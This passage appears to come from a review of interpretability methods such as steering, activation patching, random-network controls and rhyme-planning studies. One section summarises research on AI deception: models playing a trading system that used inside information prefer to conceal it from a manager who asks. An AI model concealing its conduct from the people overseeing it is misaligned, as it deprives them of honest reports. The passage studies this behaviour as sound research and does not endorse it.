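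Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. Researchers often compute a direction by averaging the activations over examples that have some property and subtracting the average over examples that lack it. They add this direction to the activations while the network processes a new prompt, then compare the output with the unsteered output. A reliable change shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the network normally uses it, since adding a large multiple of it can produce activations that ordinary text never would.

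Activation patching replaces part of the internal state with the state from another input. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and records its activations, then runs the second normally and gets "Rome". In a third run, the network processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activations at one layer and one position with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", those activations carried information about the landmark and the later layers used it. The result can be put on a scale:

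patch score = (patched − unpatched) / (source − unpatched)

If the probability of "Paris" is 90% in the Eiffel Tower run, 2% in the Colosseum run and 46% after the patch, the score is (46 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 0.5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the patched state may not be the only cause even when the score is near 1, and that the state may still matter when a patch fails.

Researchers rarely know in advance where to patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes exploratory patching, which usually tries one location at a time, from confirmatory patching, which replaces many parts at once to check a specific hypothesis. With 32 layers and ten positions, there are 320 possible single patches, and the largest of their noisy effects will usually be an overestimate. Single patches can also miss interactions between parts. *What Can Activation Patching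 Actually Establish?* (2026) found that, across 185 runs, single patches often constrained an interaction far more weakly than joint patches did.

### What would a meaningless intervention do?

Any intervention disturbs the network, so researchers need to know how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone. The simplest check is to patch a state with itself, as *RouteVerify* (2026) does. If the output changes, the patching software has a fault.

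Minimal pairs limit the differences that a patch can carry from one prompt to the other. The two landmark prompts differ only in the landmark. If one were also in French, the patch might change the answer because of the language. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) adds two controls for patches to attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. One takes the replacement state from a prompt that follows the same rule with different words, which shows whether the effect depends on the particular words. The other patches the same number of randomly chosen heads.

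The usual control for steering is a random direction of the same length, which can itself change the model's output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories towards or away from a category labelled "social". At one strength, a random direction lowered the share of social outcomes by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. Compared with the random direction, a direction taken from a probe raised the share by 23.7 points, and the reverse of that direction lowered it by 17.8. The reverse direction therefore lowered the share by about 24 points compared with no steering, but the effect of a random direction accounted for over a quarter of that drop.

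A steering direction can outperform random directions without having the effect its name suggests. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered four models on multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built their directions from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, so a direction towards "expected" might steer a model towards that meaning or merely towards the letter C. To test which, they kept the directions fixed and changed which letter stood for each answer.

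With the original letters, steering raised the target answer's score, relative to the answer it was meant to suppress, by 4.63 more than random directions did. When the letters were reassigned so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the old letter's advantage still grew by 3.00, while the intended meaning's fell by 0.33, so the directions had mostly captured letters. On a different dataset, which asked whether actions were good or bad, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter. Passing this check on one task therefore does not show that directions found for another task would pass it.

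### The dead salmon and the untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis did not correct for multiple testing, which is also a problem when researchers test 26 electrodes separately.

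Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, use a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, as the equivalent of the dead salmon. They trained probes on real networks and on 100 randomised copies. Two tasks used BERT, an early language model from Google, and the third used the small model Pythia 160M.

| Information | Trained network against guessing | Trained network against randomised copies |
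|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | Better at every layer | No reliable difference at any layer |
| Parts of speech | Better at every layer | Better only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Better at every layer | Better by the final layers |

Correcting for multiple tests would not change this result, because the information is still there after the layers are randomised. A review that contains "wonderful" is probably positive, and random layers scramble the words without erasing them. In the geography test, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained representations of the words and randomised only the layers above. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and a probe could still explain 38% after all the random layers. Guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim that the network computed something.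 The non-significant sentiment result also doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment.

Their remedy is to run the whole analysis on B randomised networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 randomised networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 randomised networks, p falls below 0.05 only if none of them matches the trained one. If researchers compare a steering direction with a single random direction, their test of whether it is unusual among directions can't give a p below 0.5, however many stories they collect.

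Instead of randomising every weight, researchers can shuffle the labels, randomise a single block of layers or use a partly trained network. Each comparison answers a different question. Researchers can also use random networks as controls for claims about features. Heap and colleagues (2025) give their result in the title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that features from random networks tend to respond to single tokens, while those from the later layers of trained networks can represent more abstract concepts. A better metric might therefore distinguish features of trained networks from those of random ones.

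A finding that beats every random network may still fit several explanations. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a small network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Deleting either unit alone changes nothing, because the other still produces the right output. A researcher who deletes one unit at a time could therefore conclude that neither matters. Setting either unit to 1 when X is 0 changes the output to 1, which reveals that unit's influence. Real networks often contain such backup routes, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose them. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to report every explanation that fits the evidence, with its uncertainty, instead of picking one.

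### A correct count behind a wrong answer

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. But probes read the length of such lists from the activations almost perfectly. In the 1B model, they explained over 99% of the variation in length from the first layer onwards, including at the layer where the wrong answer became dominant. Venkatesh concludes that these models represent the count and that a late layer overwrites it. If so, a wrong answer does not show that the computation is missing.

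The probe is the weaker part of the evidence. Venkatesh trained it on 13 lists of 3 to 15 repeated words, so the count always equalled the length of the list. He reports no test on a randomised network, where a probe might also succeed. Even random attention mixes information from earlier tokens, and the share of those tokens that are "apple" rises with the length of the list. Lists with a few other words mixed in would separate the count from the length.

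Interventions give better evidence, at least for the larger model. When Venkatesh replaced the output of one late block in the 3B model with the block's average output on other lists, the model gave the right answer for lists of 8, 9 and 11 apples. It answered 11 for ten apples and 13 for twelve, both wrong but much closer than 14 for ten. In the 1B model, deleting the suspected block never corrected a wrong answer. For lists of 12 and 15, it changed the answer from 8 to 16.

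Putting commas between the words also helped the 3B model. It correctly counted ten apples, and nine when a banana replaced one, but it still miscounted ten different words. So the 3B model can count repeated words, but the spaces interfere. For the 1B model, the probe is the main evidence for a hidden correct count.

### Do models need their reasoning vectors?

Some experimental models reason in vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. Before answering, two of them, Coconut and CODI, repeatedly feed the last layer's activations back in as the next input. Coconut's developers tested it on logic puzzles that ask which of two categories something belongs to. They reported that its vectors held several possible chains of facts at once and gradually settled on the right one, which looked like a search.

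Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, cut the sequence of vectors short and forced the models to answer. On the logic puzzles, both models usually gave the same answer without any vectors. On arithmetic, they generally needed half to two-thirds of them. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, also removed the vectors, and added a control model that had no feedback and used fixed, learned tokens in place of the vectors. The table gives accuracy in percent.

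| Model | Logic | Logic, vectors removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, altered training order | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Fixed tokens, no feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

The control model showed the same apparent search as Coconut, so the pattern is not evidence that feeding activations back produces a search. Coconut also solved the puzzles just as well without its vectors, though it clearly depended on them for arithmetic. The odd rise from 30.8% to 39.1% in the second row may be a result of training. Coconut's training starts with written steps and gradually replaces them with vectors, and the altered version kept returning to other stages. Without vectors, it may have gone back to writing out its steps, which would explain a score close to the 41.9%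 of a model trained to do so.

To find out what the vectors contain, Dilgren and Wiegreffe translated each arithmetic vector into its ten most likely tokens and searched these for the numbers in a correct worked solution, in order. Counting numbers from the question as already available, they found a full solution behind 93% of Coconut's right answers and 71% of CODI's. As a control, they searched for five solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five only 7% of the time for Coconut and 2% for CODI, so the search was not loose enough to find just any solution. However, Aswal and colleagues found intermediate results more often in their control model than in CODI. The vectors do contain the numbers, but a model doesn't need the feedback mechanism to produce them.

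Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped the vectors between questions instead of removing them. In four larger models trained with Coconut's method, this lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by at most 3.4 points. Swapping written steps lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points. However, they had trained the models on logic puzzles, and a knowledge test may require little computation in the vectors.

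Even on the logic puzzles, the vectors can affect the model's answers. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in them to which the model's error was most sensitive and strongly amplified those directions. In Coconut and the control model, this changed answers significantly more often than amplifying random directions did. As with units A and B, a state can affect a network's answer when present even if the network doesn't need it.

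### Deceptive outputs and deceptive mechanisms

A claim that a model deceives people is also a claim about why it gave a false answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes four mistakes researchers can make about the reason. They may treat a later report as proof of an earlier hidden choice, or a randomly sampled answer as proof that the model preferred it. They may also assume that a model prefers a false answer because the answer misleads someone, or credit the model with a strategy that came from the prompt or the training text.

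Shkolnikov tested these points on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B by saving the internal state partway through a conversation and asking different questions from that state. In one game, the prompt told the model to choose secretly among ten options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, and so was the internal state, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When asked later, the models spread their answers over the ten options. When the prompt named a secret choice instead, the models gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability. The drift in answers almost disappeared once there was a choice to remember, although an earlier study had interpreted changing answers in a similar game as drifting beliefs.

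Reading the probabilities also shows whether an answer was the model's most probable one or a less probable one drawn by chance. In questions about an equipment log, sampling sometimes returned a false answer that had a lower probability than the true one.

Other tests found something closer to a deceptive mechanism. The model played a trading system that had used inside information, and its manager asked whether it had known beforehand. Averaged across question wordings, the preference for concealment was 33 points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager did not already know. The effect depended heavily on wording. The difference was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones. A follow-up could not establish that the manager's beliefs explained the effect.

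Shkolnikov then compared a prompt that gave the model a goal and a reason to conceal with one that also spelled out the strategy. Spelling out the strategy raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. That experiment was not preregistered, and it doesn't show where a strategy comes from when the prompt supplies none.

The paper also lists its own errors. One analysis of the guessing game matched records from the wrong conditions. After rerunning it, Shkolnikov withdrew an earlier interpretation, labelled F13, of prompts that order the model to override its instructions and reveal its choice. The corrected analysis shows that these prompts change the answer mainly when there is no choice to reveal. Shkolnikov had preregistered the experiment, but preregistration can't detect mistakes in matching records. In the trading scenario, the models also failed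 checks on whether they understood when concealment would save or cost money. Shkolnikov reports how the payoffs changed their answers but does not count the result as evidence that the models were responding to the money.

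## Do language models plan words ahead? A claim tested across models

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The model could have improvised, choosing each word as it came and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have planned, settling on "rabbit" first and choosing the other words so that the line could end there. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so the researchers looked inside the network to find out which one the model used.

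The researchers used an auxiliary model to isolate features, which are directions in a network's activations that each seem to stand for one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line-break token, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then suppressed these features and added one for "green", at one token of the prompt at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" there also changed the words before the rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made Claude end its line with that word 70% of the time.

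Where the effect occurs matters most, because the two accounts predict different positions. If Claude improvised, the effect of a change at the line break should have faded by the end of the line, and a change just before the rhyme should have worked best.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out several gaps in the evidence. Lindsey and colleagues gave no baseline probabilities or numerical steering strength. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the auxiliary model missed some or because Claude does not always plan. Both models are proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the whole experiment. With only 25 poems, the 95% interval around 70% runs from about 50% to 84%, if each poem counts as one independent observation.

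### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if it meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation causes the network to produce a particular word later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the network to write words that prepare for the planned one. A network completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

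Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses "a" and "an", as the brain-response experiments did. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion (B) parameters, on 458 such descriptions, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an".

All five models usually got "a" right, but the two smallest did so by always writing "a". Accuracy on "an" rose with size, and only the 14B model exceeded 80%. The small models could find the answer but did not choose the word before it to match. In a similar test with "is" and "are", they worked out the right number of animals but wrote "there are 1 dog".

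The researchers then looked for features active at the last word of the prompt that represented the planned noun. Setting these features to zero made the correct article less likely in sentences that needed "an", and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in sentences the model had got wrong. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a". This fits a mechanism in which "a" is the default and the planned noun overrides it. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

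There were two other possible explanations. First, the "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly because the two words go together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed, which left only the direct route. The effect was much weaker, and boosting now did harm as often as good, so most of the influence passed through other features, such as ones that promote "an". Second, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, which would involve no planning. This is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the researchers found the same mechanism.

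The result did not extend to Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la". The models had few planning features there, and the interventions had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suspect this is because the models are weaker in Spanish.

They also showed why they insist on interventions. A probe on the last token of a story prompt could often predict which animal the model would introduce in its next sentence. But when the researchers replaced that token's activations at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the other animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The information the probe used therefore predicted the animal but had little effect on which animal appeared.

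### Rhymes in the Qwen models

The "accountant" test involves planning only one word ahead. Claude's couplet would require planning a whole line, so Hanna and Ameisen also gave the Qwen models the first lines of 985 couplets to complete. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time.

The model usually appeared to improvise, beginning the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that respond to an approaching line ending became active and caused the network to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When the researchers boosted these features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too soon.

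The results still met the first condition for planning. When the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those of a couplet with a different rhyme, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

To test the second condition, the researchers took second lines written with and without this steering, removed the last word of each and had the steered model fill it in. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when completing the lines written with steering. It produced the rhyme about equally often in both sets. Steering changed the words in the middle of the line, but not in a way that clearly helped the new rhyme. In the two largest models, the results slightly favoured preparation.

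Some features in the larger models did seem to plan short phrases. Boosting a feature for "night" in the middle of an ordinary story led one model to write that a girl "saw a cat in the night", where "in the" prepares for the noun. But even with the 14B model, only 10% of steered outputs made sense and contained the intended word, with the words before it adapted to fit.

### Twenty-three more models

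Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?* They tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and describe implicit planning as universal, present even in the smallest model.

They steered with differences between average activations instead of features. To turn an "-ing" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme, for example, they averaged the activations at the ends of 85 first lines of each kind, then added 1.5 times the difference between the averages to the activations at a single token. When that token was the last word of the first line, nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

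That result could come from either planning or improvisation. A model that improvises its rhyme also has to use the last word of the first line to get the rhyme sound. If steering makes the activations at "wing" resemble those at "light", the model will get the wrong sound when it chooses the rhyme, even if it had no plan until then. Steering at the line break is closer to the test on Claude, and it had a pronounced effect in only two of the model types, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

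Maar and colleagues found better evidence of planning in the words before the rhyme. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish what was left. Given "And stood for years, enduring every", a model might write "trick", even though the first line, which ended in "brick", had been removed. All the models produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance. When the researchers had steered the second line towards a new rhyme, the models also produced that rhyme sound more often than chance, so the topic of the first line can't be the whole explanation.

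Meaning could still play a part. Lines that end in "night" and "light" are related in meaning as well as sound, and the average may capture some of that meaning. A model steered towards "-ight" might then write about darkness and end on "night" because it fits the topic. Testing rhyme families made up of unrelated words, or comparing the results with steering towards the topic alone, would help to separate the effect of meaning from that of rhyme.

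The two studies also tested the second line differently. Hanna and Ameisen's model was still influenced by steering when it supplied the missing word. That influence could have produced the new rhyme in almost any line, hiding a small effect of preparation. In Maar and colleagues' test, the model had only the line to go on, so even slight preparation could show up in the results. Both results would be compatible with weak preparation in the Qwen models.

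Maar and colleagues found a similar effect with questions whose answers need "a" or "an". Steering the models towards a different noun, such as "whale" instead of "elephant", shifted the article in all 23 of them. Their prompts included one example answer with each article, whereas Hanna and Ameisen gave a single example that usually contained "a". That may be one reason the smallest Qwen models in the earlier test never wrote "an".

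The claim that a model plans a rhyme sound is also weaker than the claim that it plans a specific word. Lindsey and colleagues reported features for the word "rabbit" itself. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between the rhyming words "night" and "light", they could change the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning a specific word may require a larger model.

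### A readable rhyme that most models don't use

If planning at the line break develops as models grow, a probe there should predict the rhyme better in larger models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found this in three model families. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, a probe at the line break was at best 11 percentage points more accurate than one at the first word of the second line. The gap was 38 points in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero up to 8B but clear in the largest models.

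A control with ordinary text helps rule out a general ability to see ahead. In that text, probes predicted words eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. They predicted the rhymes far more accurately at a similar distance, about eight tokens after the line break on average.

Even so, the line break might contain information about the rhyme only because the network copies it from the preceding word. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui took five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". While a model wrote the second line for "fright", they replaced its activations at one token with those from the "fear" version. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the replacement word.

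| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The probe signal grew with model size in all three families, but only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. The other models still used the last word. A researcher who used only probes would have concluded that all three families develop the same planning mechanism as their models get larger.

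In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme information seems to move from the last word to the line break partway through the network. Replacing the last word had a strong effect up to about layer 30. After that, its effect fell sharply and the effect of replacing the line break rose. Five attention heads accounted for most of the transfer. Sending the replacement word's information through those five heads changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the best single layer. Five randomly chosen heads had no effect.

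Each percentage in the table comes from 100 lines, but only five pairs of prompts produced those lines. Ma and Rui allowed for this in their layer-by-layer analysis, where the interval around 63% runs from 48% to 78%. The interval is wide, but the other models' results fall far outside it.

Maar and colleagues found that the same model, Gemma 3 27B, could still rhyme well when they stopped it from attending to only the last word or only the line break, but not when they blocked both. The line break therefore carries information about the rhyme, but the model can also get it from the last word. Neither study establishes that the model has chosen a particular word by the time it reaches the line break.

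### Splitting the claim into three parts

Jacopin had already looked for the Claude result in small models. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reported that two of them committed to a rhyme early and never revised it, and treated this as the pattern Lindsey and colleagues had found. The later study withdraws that reading. Steering had worked at only one token in both cases, but the token in the small models was different from the one in Claude.

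To keep these apart, Jacopin divides the original claim into three claims and tests each on four models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 1.7B. Combining the models with different feature sets and rhymes gives seven setups.

| Part of the claim | Result in the small models |
|---|---|
| Steering works at one position only | Yes, in 7 of 7 setups |
| That position is the line break | No, it is the last token of the prompt in six setups and the one before it in the seventh |
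| Features for the planned word are active at the line break | None found beyond the usual background level |

In these first tests, each prompt was a short poem that stopped just before its final rhyme. One ended with "She wandered in the dark about, And found a hidden passage", and Jacopin tried to make the next word "around". Because the model writes that word immediately after the last token of the prompt, steering at that token can push the word directly into the output. This would work as easily in a model that improvises as in one that plans ahead.

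Jacopin checked this with random features. In the three setups with the largest effects, most random features also had their greatest influence at the last token, each on the word it promoted most. Having one effective position is therefore partly a general property of steering. But the effect was much larger for the chosen features, which gave the target word a probability of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama, while no random feature raised the probability of its own word above 0.003. After Jacopin shuffled Gemma's trained weights, the same procedure no longer produced the effect.

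A wider set of older results showed the same pattern. Of its 444 combinations of prompt and added feature, 247 had a detectable effect, and in all 247 the effect was largest at the last token.

To test the third part of the claim, Jacopin examined every active feature at line breaks and at other tokens, and counted those that promoted words with the coming rhyme. In Gemma, these made up 0.00% of the active features at line breaks and 0.28% in the middle of lines. In Llama, the figures were 1.02% and 2.06%. The count used one prompt per setup and could detect a plan only if the features promoted recognisable rhyme words.

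The same limitation affects the steering tests. Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing backwards from Claude's final word. Jacopin had no tool to do this with the available feature sets and instead searched for features that promote rhyme words. Such a search favours features that make the model say a word immediately over features that represent it for later use. The features that Jacopin "suppressed" were also inactive at the position where steering worked, so there was no plan to remove, and subtracting them only added a push in the opposite direction.

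The study also corrects a mistake in the earlier paper's code, which read activations from the wrong point in the network. The code had reported values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36 for three rhyme features in Gemma at the last token. The corrected values are all exactly zero.

### How a ratio of 33,860 can mean almost nothing

Researchers often report steering effects as a ratio, the probability of a word with steering divided by its probability without it. The table shows four of Jacopin's seven setups, each at its best strength and position.

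| Setup | Probability before | Ratio | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.000000048 | 9,974,880 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000011 | 806,260 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, smaller feature set | 0.00000027 | 33,860 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, larger feature set | 0.000000029 | 157 | 0.0000045 |

In the third row, steering made the word 33,860 times as probable, but this raised its probability only from about one in four million to 0.009, or about one in 110. The ratio is also a poor way to compare setups because it depends on the starting probability. A word that starts at 10% can never have a ratio above 10, even if steering makes it certain. Gemma's ratio is twelve times Llama's, although the steered word is much more likely in Llama.

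The result in the third row also depends heavily on the choice of feature. The first feature Jacopin tried gave a ratio of 3.5, and a feature closer to the target word gave 33,860. In another setup, the broader feature worked better. The best strength also varied from 1 to 25 between setups, so a study that used one strength and one hand-picked feature could have reported very different results for the same model, depending on which it chose.

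Ratios were misleading even in the controls. Jacopin had registered a prediction that random steering would never raise the target word's probability more than tenfold. It often did when the target was a common word such as "that", although the probability stayed below 0.00007. Jacopin then switched to judging the control by the probability itself and disclosed the change. The switch is reasonable, but Jacopin made it after seeing the data. The real Qwen feature in the third row also beat the best random one by only a factor of four, and Jacopin does not count that setup as evidence for the chosen feature.

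### When the model has a whole line to write

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin cut the poems off at the line break before the last line, steered the models there, and let them write the last line themselves. This setup is much closer to the test on Claude. It produced 8,640 lines, 720 per condition for Gemma 2 2B with its main feature set.

Steering Gemma toward "around" changed the first word of the line but did not control how the line ended. "Around" was the first word of 703 of the 720 steered lines and of none of the unsteered ones. A typical steered line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about", as the poem required.

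By Jacopin's registered measure, the steering also seemed to have a small effect on the rhyme. The number of lines ending with the new sound, as in "around" or "found", rose from 21 to 38. But the steering puts "around" into the line, and a line that just repeats it at the end counts as a success. Jacopin recounted the lines under stricter rules.

| Which lines count as having the new rhyme | Unsteered | Steered | p |
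|---|---|---|---|
| Any line that ends with the new sound (registered) | 21 | 38 | .03 |
| Only if the last word is not "around" itself | 17 | 23 | .42 |
| Only if "around" does not come before the last word | 20 | 4 | .001 |
| Only if "around" appears nowhere in the line | 17 | 0 | .00001 |

The gain shrinks under the second rule and becomes a loss under the third and fourth. Jacopin concludes that steering added no real changes of rhyme and removed the ones the model would have produced by chance. The recount was exploratory, because Jacopin chose the rules after seeing the data.

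The loss is less meaningful than its p-values suggest. Under the last rule, 703 of the 720 steered lines can't count, whatever they end with, because they contain "around", so only 17 are left. Among the unsteered lines without the word, 17 of 715 (2.4%) had the new rhyme. At that rate, we would expect 0.4 such lines among the 17 remaining steered lines, and none about two-thirds of the time. The recount gives good reason to distrust the rise from 21 to 38, but it does not show that steering makes the new rhyme less likely.

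The second rule is the fairest of the four because it keeps nearly all the lines, and it shows no clear effect. The other three setups in this test had at most four lines with the new rhyme under any condition. Jacopin calculates that the experiment could have detected a change in as few as 1.3% to 6.1% of lines, depending on the setup, so an effect like the 70% in Claude would have been obvious. But these limits treat the lines as independent, and Gemma's 720 lines come from only four poems, so the limits describe these poems better than poems in general.

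### Replacing everything at the line break

When steering fails, the reason could still be that Jacopin had identified the wrong features. Activation patching avoids this problem because it copies whatever the network has stored at a token, so no one has to identify the features first.

Jacopin tested Gemma 2 2B on pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break before the last line, except for the word just before that break, which set a different rhyme in each poem. Jacopin replaced the activations at one poem's line break, at every layer, with those from the other poem, and the model then wrote the last line. If the model had stored its planned rhyme at the line break, the last line should have followed the other poem's rhyme.

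With patching, the last line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases (0.9%), compared with 4 without patching (p = .12). Even a complete transfer would not have changed every line, because Gemma does not rhyme reliably. Without patching, it rhymed correctly in 357 of the 1,260 lines (28%), so a complete transfer might have produced the other poem's rhyme about that often.

The line break's activations differed between the two poems, so they did contain some information about the word before the break. Patching also made the model start its line with the other poem's rhyme word 33 times, compared with 4 without patching. As with steering, patching affected only the next word.

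Several checks make a technical fault unlikely. Replacing a poem's activations with copies of themselves changed nothing, and neither did patching in the middle of a line, where the two poems were still identical. An earlier version of the code failed the second check, which exposed a bug. Ma and Rui's results show that this kind of test can change a rhyme in a model of similar size. In Gemma 3 4B, replacing the activations at the last word changed the rhyme 78% of the time, while replacing those at the line break never did.

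The patching test covers only Gemma, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8% of lines with this type of poem, too few to detect a change. The 1,260 lines also come from just seven pairings of poems, so the test could have missed a plan that Gemma uses only occasionally.

### Scale, a hidden plan or improvisation

Jacopin considers three explanations for the difference from Claude, one of which is scale. Jacopin estimates that the small models are two to three orders of magnitude smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with size in the Qwen models. If scale explains the difference, the original claim would hold only for models above a certain size.

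Results from larger models show that this is too simple. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B do not use the line break, while Gemma 3 27B does. Judging by Maar and colleagues' steering, so does the much smaller Gemma 2 9B. Within the Gemma 3 family, the effect is absent at 12B and strong at 27B, which looks like a threshold. But only one model is above that threshold, and nobody has trained a second to see whether the effect returns. How Google designs or trains its Gemma models may matter as much as their size. Even among Jacopin's smallest models, the effect does not consistently increase with size, as the 0.6B Qwen model responded slightly more to steering than the 1.7B one.

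Alternatively, the small models may plan in a form that the features don't capture. The patching result is strong evidence against this for the line break in Gemma 2 2B, because patching would have transferred a plan stored there in any form. The result doesn't rule out plans stored at other tokens, and it doesn't apply to the three models that Jacopin could not patch.

The third explanation is that small models improvise their rhymes. Jacopin calls this the simplest account but presents it as an inference from the absence of evidence for planning. An earlier version of the paper, which reviewers criticised, made the claim more firmly. Hanna and Ameisen provide some positive evidence for it. They found that the Qwen models retrieve the rhyme near the end of the line, and they could make the models retrieve it earlier. But pure improvisation would not explain "an accountant" or "in the night".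 Most likely, the small and medium-sized models plan a word or two ahead and choose the rhyme late.

Jacopin stresses that none of these experiments tests Claude. Newer evidence on Claude comes from Anthropic itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a model's activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from that description. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions show Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". This extends the original finding to a newer model with a different method. But a description of activations, like a probe, can pick up information that the model doesn't use. Ma and Rui could read the rhyme at the line break in Llama 3.1 70B, though that model made almost no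 use of it.

Jacopin's main open question is which model is the smallest to show the whole pattern found in Claude, including features at the line break for the planned word. Gemma 3 27B is the obvious candidate. Researchers could patch the model at the line break, keep the lines in which the rhyme changes, and remove the first line and the rhyme word. If an unpatched copy then completes those lines with the new rhyme more often than it completes ordinary lines with that rhyme, the patched model was preparing for the rhyme as it wrote.

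## What a failed or a successful replication shows

Jacopin did not find Claude's rhyme planning in small models, possibly because only larger models plan this way. Defenders of an effect can point to a difference like this after any failed replication. *Replication and the Establishment of Scientific Truth* takes the argument furthest, claiming that exact replications don't exist, so neither a failed replication nor the original study can settle whether a phenomenon is real. That is true if "settle" means to prove beyond doubt. But many differences between two studies don't affect the result, and researchers can test the ones that might.

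### When is a boundary condition more than an excuse?

Occasionally the data show that a replication could not have detected the effect. *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien, 2019) describes a study of charitable giving in which 11.8% of participants donated after receiving a letter. The replication used a mass email instead, and fewer than one recipient in 50,000 donated. When so few people donate, even a much better message makes no measurable difference. Anyone can see this problem from the overall donation rate, without knowing which message did better.

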